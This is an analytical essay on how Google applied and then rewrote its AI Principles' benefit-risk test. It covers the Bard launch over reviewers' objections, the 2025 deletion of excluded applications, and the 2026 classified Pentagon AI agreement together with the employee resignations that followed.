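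### Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had a comparable consumer product. Google's leaders declared a "code red" that December, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal. The report drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

That month, Jen Gennai told the Responsible Innovation team that faster releases might require some compromises. Google scored products on their readiness for launch, and engineers still had to reach 100 percent on child safety. But Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness. The fairness figure is the closest thing to a public threshold from the period, although it measured readiness on one issue rather than benefits against risks.

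One employee who tested Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

Members of Gennai's team then said in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled the evaluation in March. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterward and called it an "experiment."

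Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who had "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch," with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

The two accounts conflict over Gennai's role, but in her reply she did not dispute that reviewers thought Bard was not ready. If her account is right, the escalation process worked as designed, since senior executives had always had the final say. The executives' reasons for disagreeing with the reviewers matter more. They may have thought that limits and warnings reduced the risk enough, and some employees did believe Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Gennai did not mention any benefit to the public in her statement, so it does not show that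 the launch passed the benefit-risk test.

In the Bard case study in its 2023 report, Google described a gradual launch with trusted testers, extensive attempts to provoke harmful answers, and buttons for user feedback. It also mentioned that generative AI can produce offensive or inaccurate output. It left out the reviewers' negative evaluation, the executives' decision and the reasons for it, although it had promised "tough lessons learned" in the introduction.

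### What the reports disclosed

Google reported that its central team conducted "hundreds" of reviews in 2022, and that most projects won approval if they adopted the reviewers' suggestions. It reported more than 500 reviews for 2023, more than double the previous year's number. Most of these covered the use of generative AI models in products, services and features.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Google's other statements. If the 2023 total was only slightly above 500, the 2022 total was about 250 at most. Yet in 2022 Google wrote that reviewers could draw on thousands of reviews since 2019. The larger figure may have included reviews by specialist committees, such as those for Cloud and health, or there may have been many more reviews in earlier years.

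It is also unclear how many products avoided review altogether. According to Insurance Journal, two employees told Bloomberg in early 2023 that reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud. By the end of the year, Google wrote that it reviewed all generative AI projects. Both statements could be true if Google tightened its rules in between.

The most important omission is how often Google refused approval, which it listed as a possible outcome. A high approval rate could mean that reviewers fixed most problems or that they rarely blocked a product, and the published figures do not show which. Google also gave no benefit and risk estimates for any project, and did not say how often executives overruled reviewers.

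In *Responsible AI*, Croak and Gennai (January 2023) wrote that Google's 2022 report included case studies on how the company decided what to launch. Only one of the three in-depth studies, on Imagen and Parti, explained a decision to withhold a product. The other two covered a dataset for detecting gender bias in translation and a scale for classifying skin tones, both of which Google could share with little controversy. Croak and Gennai also wrote that responsibly developed products become successful. That may often be true, but a benefit-risk test matters most when responsible development does not lead to success.

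### The team's split in January 2024

The Responsible Innovation team moved into Google's Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022, and Google split the team up in January 2024. Gennai and Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left the company's review team that month, according to Chen (2024) in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*.

The team had about 30 people, and Google apparently laid off none of them in the split, according to *Google restructures its principal AI ethics group*. About 10 percent stayed, and the rest joined the trust and safety team, which fights abuse of Google's services.

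According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Google said that the work would continue and that the change put the team at the center of its trust and safety efforts. The change could have given reviewers more staff and better information about how people misuse products. But Google did not explain how it would divide responsibility for AI Principles reviews, and some employees doubted that Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

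## The February 2025 rewrite and the test in use since

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives of 2018 with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The benefit-risk test became the first of four bullet points under "Bold innovation." In it, Google committed to developing and deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks." Google removed most of the text that had surrounded the test.

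| | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Be socially beneficial" | "Bold innovation" |
| What Google considers | "a broad range of social and economic factors" | Nothing listed |
| Whose judgment | "we believe" | Not stated |
| Margin | "substantially exceed" | "substantially outweigh" |
| Costs | "foreseeable risks and downsides" | "foreseeable risks" |
| Local norms | A promise to respect them | None |
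| Free release | A promise to "thoughtfully evaluate" it | A general aim of making breakthroughs "broadly available" |
| Excluded applications | Four kinds | None |
| Material risk of harm | Proceed "only where" benefits substantially outweigh risks | No separate rule |
| International law and human rights | No AI whose purpose conflicts with them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them |

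The required margin is the same, since "exceed" and "outweigh" mean the same thing here. Google had already used shorter versions of the sentence in its 2021 and 2022 reports. Without "downsides", a reviewer who follows the new wording closely could leave out certain drawbacks, such as a model's electricity use. Dropping "we believe" makes the promise stricter on paper, because a sincere but mistaken belief would no longer satisfy it, although Google still makes the estimates in practice.

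The deletion of "only" from "only where" matters more. In the 2018 material-harm rule, that phrase was Google's one express promise not to proceed when a project failed the test. The new bullet keeps "where" and is part of a list describing what bold innovation means. Google could now build something that fails the test without breaking any explicit commitment in the AI Principles, although its executives have continued to describe the test as a requirement.

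### Google's reasons

Google's announcement of the rewrite, which Demis Hassabis co-wrote, did not mention the deleted list. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the company's Gemini models. The announcement gave three main reasons for the update:

- AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, about as pervasive as mobile phones.
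- The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks of their own, which companies could use as common standards.
- Countries were competing for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate on AI that, among other things, "supports national security."

Google also promised to keep assessing whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the potential risks. It would consider whether the work needed custom development or relied on widely available technology, which is roughly what remains of the four factors in the old seventh principle.

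Hassabis addressed military work more directly a few days later. "The benefits have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He argued that large language models had become a commodity and that Western democratic values were under threat. He wanted Google to help defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but noted that some countries were building them.

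These are good reasons for working with governments, but weaker ones for deleting the list. Google had said in 2018 that it would work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, and the list did not rule out defending against biological attacks. The commodity argument also applies to both harm and benefit, as it did with Imagen. If an army can get a similar model elsewhere, Google's agreement adds little of either.

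A better argument for deleting the list is that a fixed ban sometimes rules out work that Google should do. Suppose a democracy under invasion asks for help aiming its air defenses at the bombers attacking its cities. Google would probably have had to refuse under the 2018 list, however many civilians the system might save, but could agree under the benefit-risk test. Hassabis came close to this argument when he spoke of threats to democratic values, but the list already allowed the examples he chose.

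### Cases the list had ruled out

Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, thinks the flexibility is the problem. He argued in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that people adopt a principle beforehand to stop themselves from finding reasons for an exception when one looks attractive, and that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it." Human-rights advocates also objected to the deletion. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which had praised the old exclusion on human rights, counted Google among the companies retreating from such commitments.

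The effect of the deletion depends on the request. The 2018 text required Google to refuse an army that asked for software to pick human targets for a weapon, or a government that wanted a surveillance system in breach of international norms. The 2025 text lets Google weigh such requests. The 2018 list gave no clear answer if an army wanted ordinary access to a general-purpose model, because injury is not the model's principal purpose. Google had left the decision on Project Maven to its own judgment for similar reasons.

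Google kept a reference to international law and human rights, and Hassabis has relied on it. "That's all still in there," he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. But in 2018 a conflict with either was a reason to refuse a project. In 2025 Google instead promised "appropriate" oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align with user goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights. It did not say which takes priority if a user's goal conflicts with the others.

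The reference also can't replace the exclusion on weapons. The law of armed conflict permits most weapons and allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, so a legal weapon can still be one that Google had pledged not to pursue. The reference is a better substitute for the exclusion on surveillance, because human-rights law protects privacy.

The new wording is broader in that it promises due diligence, which, as the UN Guiding Principles use the term, includes looking for harmful side effects like those of the welfare-fraud system. The old exclusion did not cover such effects. But Google would keep its promise by looking for them and adding safeguards, and it did not promise to drop the project if the safeguards failed.

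### The 2025 and 2026 progress reports

If case-by-case judgment is to replace fixed rules, outsiders need to see some of the judgments. Google published its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) with the new AI Principles and described the benefit-risk test as "core" to them. But Google did not say in the report how many AI Principles reviews it had done, though it had reported more than 500 for 2023, and it described no refusals. Instead, it reported more than 300 research papers and more than 150 red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

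One case study does involve weighing benefits and risks. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in May 2024, predicts the structures of biological molecules and how they interact. It could speed up drug discovery, but it could also help someone design a biological weapon. Google proceeded in three steps:

1. During AlphaFold's development, it consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security.
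2. Google and outside experts assessed the likelihood and impact of potential benefits and risks. They compared the model with tools that scientists already had, such as the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures.
3. A council of senior internal experts reviewed the assessment and gave feedback.

The comparison with existing tools is a sensible way to avoid blaming a model for dangers that exist without it. Google then made most of the model's capabilities available for free, but it did not report which risks the experts found, how likely they thought those risks were, or why the benefits were substantially greater.

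The other case studies are mostly about safety. Google wrote that its Gemma models, which outside developers can download, scored within "acceptable thresholds" on tests for harms such as dangerous chemical knowledge, but it did not give the thresholds. Its general description of launch decisions lists "evaluation results, mitigations, and risks" as what executives assess, but does not list benefits.

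Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February, did not state the benefit-risk test. It said that the AI Principles guide expert reviews of launches, and that before a launch Google checks whether its safeguards adequately reduce the risks or whether it needs more. That is a narrower question than whether the product is worth the remaining risk. Google reported more than 350 red-teaming exercises for 2025, but again gave no count of reviews and no examples of refusals or military cases.

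The 2026 report has better evidence of benefits than of Google weighing them against harms. Google's flood forecasts triggered early cash payments in Nigeria, which helped more than 3,250 households evacuate and protect their belongings, and food insecurity fell by 90 percent. Its AI for detecting diabetic eye disease has supported nearly a million screenings. Google described accuracy tests, a large study in India and Thailand and a cost analysis for that product, so it could probably have written a full comparison of benefits and harms. It did not include the model's error rates or how the errors affected patients.

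Google also said that a forum at Google DeepMind approves the launch of new models, while central risk reviewers and several other forums handle applications. Neither report mentions the ATRC, the executive council that used to decide the hardest cases. A newer council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, but Google gave it no role in approving particular deals.

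### The drone contest

Google made two decisions about military work in early 2026, and the first suggests that its reviewers can still stop a project. Google's proposal was among the successful ones in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, but on February 11 the company told the government it was pulling out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

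Google officially gave a different reason, a lack of "resourcing," according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective. Google's explanation and the earlier one may both be partly true. Turner, a critic of Google's military work, took the episode as a sign that the company has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes."

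The 2018 list might well have ruled out drone swarms from the start, if their main purpose was to injure people. In 2026 Google reached the same result by judgment, but only after submitting a proposal and winning a place. Google cited resources rather than the AI Principles, so it set no public precedent that anyone could hold it to next time.

### The Pentagon agreement

The second decision was much bigger. On April 27, 2026, Google amended an existing contract so that the Defense Department could use its AI for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that this included API access, which lets the Pentagon connect its own software to Google's models. Google has not published the contract, so the terms come from press reports:

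- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose," as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* put it.
- Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control.
- Google will adjust its safety settings if the government asks.
- According to Turner, Google accepts that it cannot veto uses.

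*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the wording on surveillance and weapons does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to contain at least some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, and Google's did not. Only part of OpenAI's contract is public, so the comparison may make that contract look stronger than it is.

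"Lawful" is also a looser limit than it sounds. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Google's 2018 exclusion used international norms as its standard, not American law. The exclusion might not have stopped the whole agreement, but it would have given reviewers a reason to insist on a binding limit.

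A Google spokesperson defended the company's Pentagon deal by telling Axios that Google remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic was fighting in court.

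The risk of similar treatment explains why Google would want to sign, but that is a risk to Google's business, and the benefit-risk test is supposed to be about the technology's overall effects. Competitors' earlier agreements are more relevant to the test, though they reduce the benefit of Google's agreement as well as the harm.

### Whether Google weighed benefits and risks

Google has described its process for military work in general terms. At a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, Tom Lue, the unit's vice president of global affairs, said it had a "robust process" for checking defense partnerships against the AI Principles. "The north star for the analysis is whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks," he said, according to Claw Times, a website that summarized a Business Insider story based on a recording. So Google was still using the test internally, and Lue used the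 verb from the 2018 version, "exceed."

That meeting took place three months before the agreement, so it isn't evidence of how Google assessed the agreement, and Google has published no assessment of it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly informed staff about the deal, and that the closest it came was an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not mention the deal. The best evidence that Google considered the risks is the contract's wording, which names mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and so shows that Google foresaw both. There is no comparable evidence of which benefits Google expected, or of how it concluded that they substantially exceeded the risks.

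Turner doubts that Google could have weighed benefits against harms at all, because it can't know what the "lawful purposes" will be. This goes a little too far. Any company that sells a general-purpose tool has to guess how people will use it, and Google could have estimated the likely mix of office work, cyber defense, intelligence analysis and targeting. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan noted that today's large models are too big and slow to run on a drone, which makes some of the worst uses less likely for now.

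Google can correct its guesses about ordinary customers because it watches for misuse of its consumer products and decides how its safety filters work. On a classified network, however, it will probably see very little, and it has agreed to change the filters on request. If its first estimate is wrong, it may never find out, so the expected benefits should exceed the risks by a wider margin than usual, or the contract should limit the damage.

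Turner proposed such terms before Google signed. His 25-page framework would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, while allowing uses such as missile defense. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division and a ten-day limit on delays. Executives could have overruled it, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any such decision. Turner wrote that Hassabis sent the proposal to senior policy staff, who never answered him. This is one participant's account, and Google may have had reasons he didn't know about. The Pentagon might also have rejected the terms, as it did Anthropic's.

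### Opposition and resignations

More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, and one researcher put the total at around a thousand by early May. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

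Google let the Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested, but this time it did not back down. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position and that after 2018 Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize.

Turner quit, and his last day was June 9, according to his article *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026). Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also resigned over the military contracts that month. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on making electrical grids more efficient, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israel. She wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society,"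 according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

Liguori in effect applied Google's own test and reached the opposite conclusion. She was judging general-purpose AI as a whole, not just one contract, and like Google, she did not quantify her judgment. Their disagreement shows that the test does little to resolve disputes when people differ about which effects matter most.

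Turner also accused Hassabis of misdescribing the rewrite. In April 2025, a year before the Pentagon agreement, Hassabis had told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He explained that the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. That fairly describes the benefit-risk test, which requires the same margin as in 2018. But he was wrong about the AI Principles as a whole, because Google used to apply the test only to work that its other exclusions did not rule out.

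Hassabis also told Axios in February 2025 that he was comfortable because Google had "the right committees" and the right people in senior positions to think through difficult tradeoffs. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), in August 2026 he gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind to become its chairman, and Jeff Dean, the chief scientist whom Turner had wanted to run the review body, left to start a company. Neither man publicly linked his move to the Pentagon agreement. But a safeguard that depends on who holds senior positions can change whenever those people do, and the AI Principles no longer list exclusions that would bind their successors.
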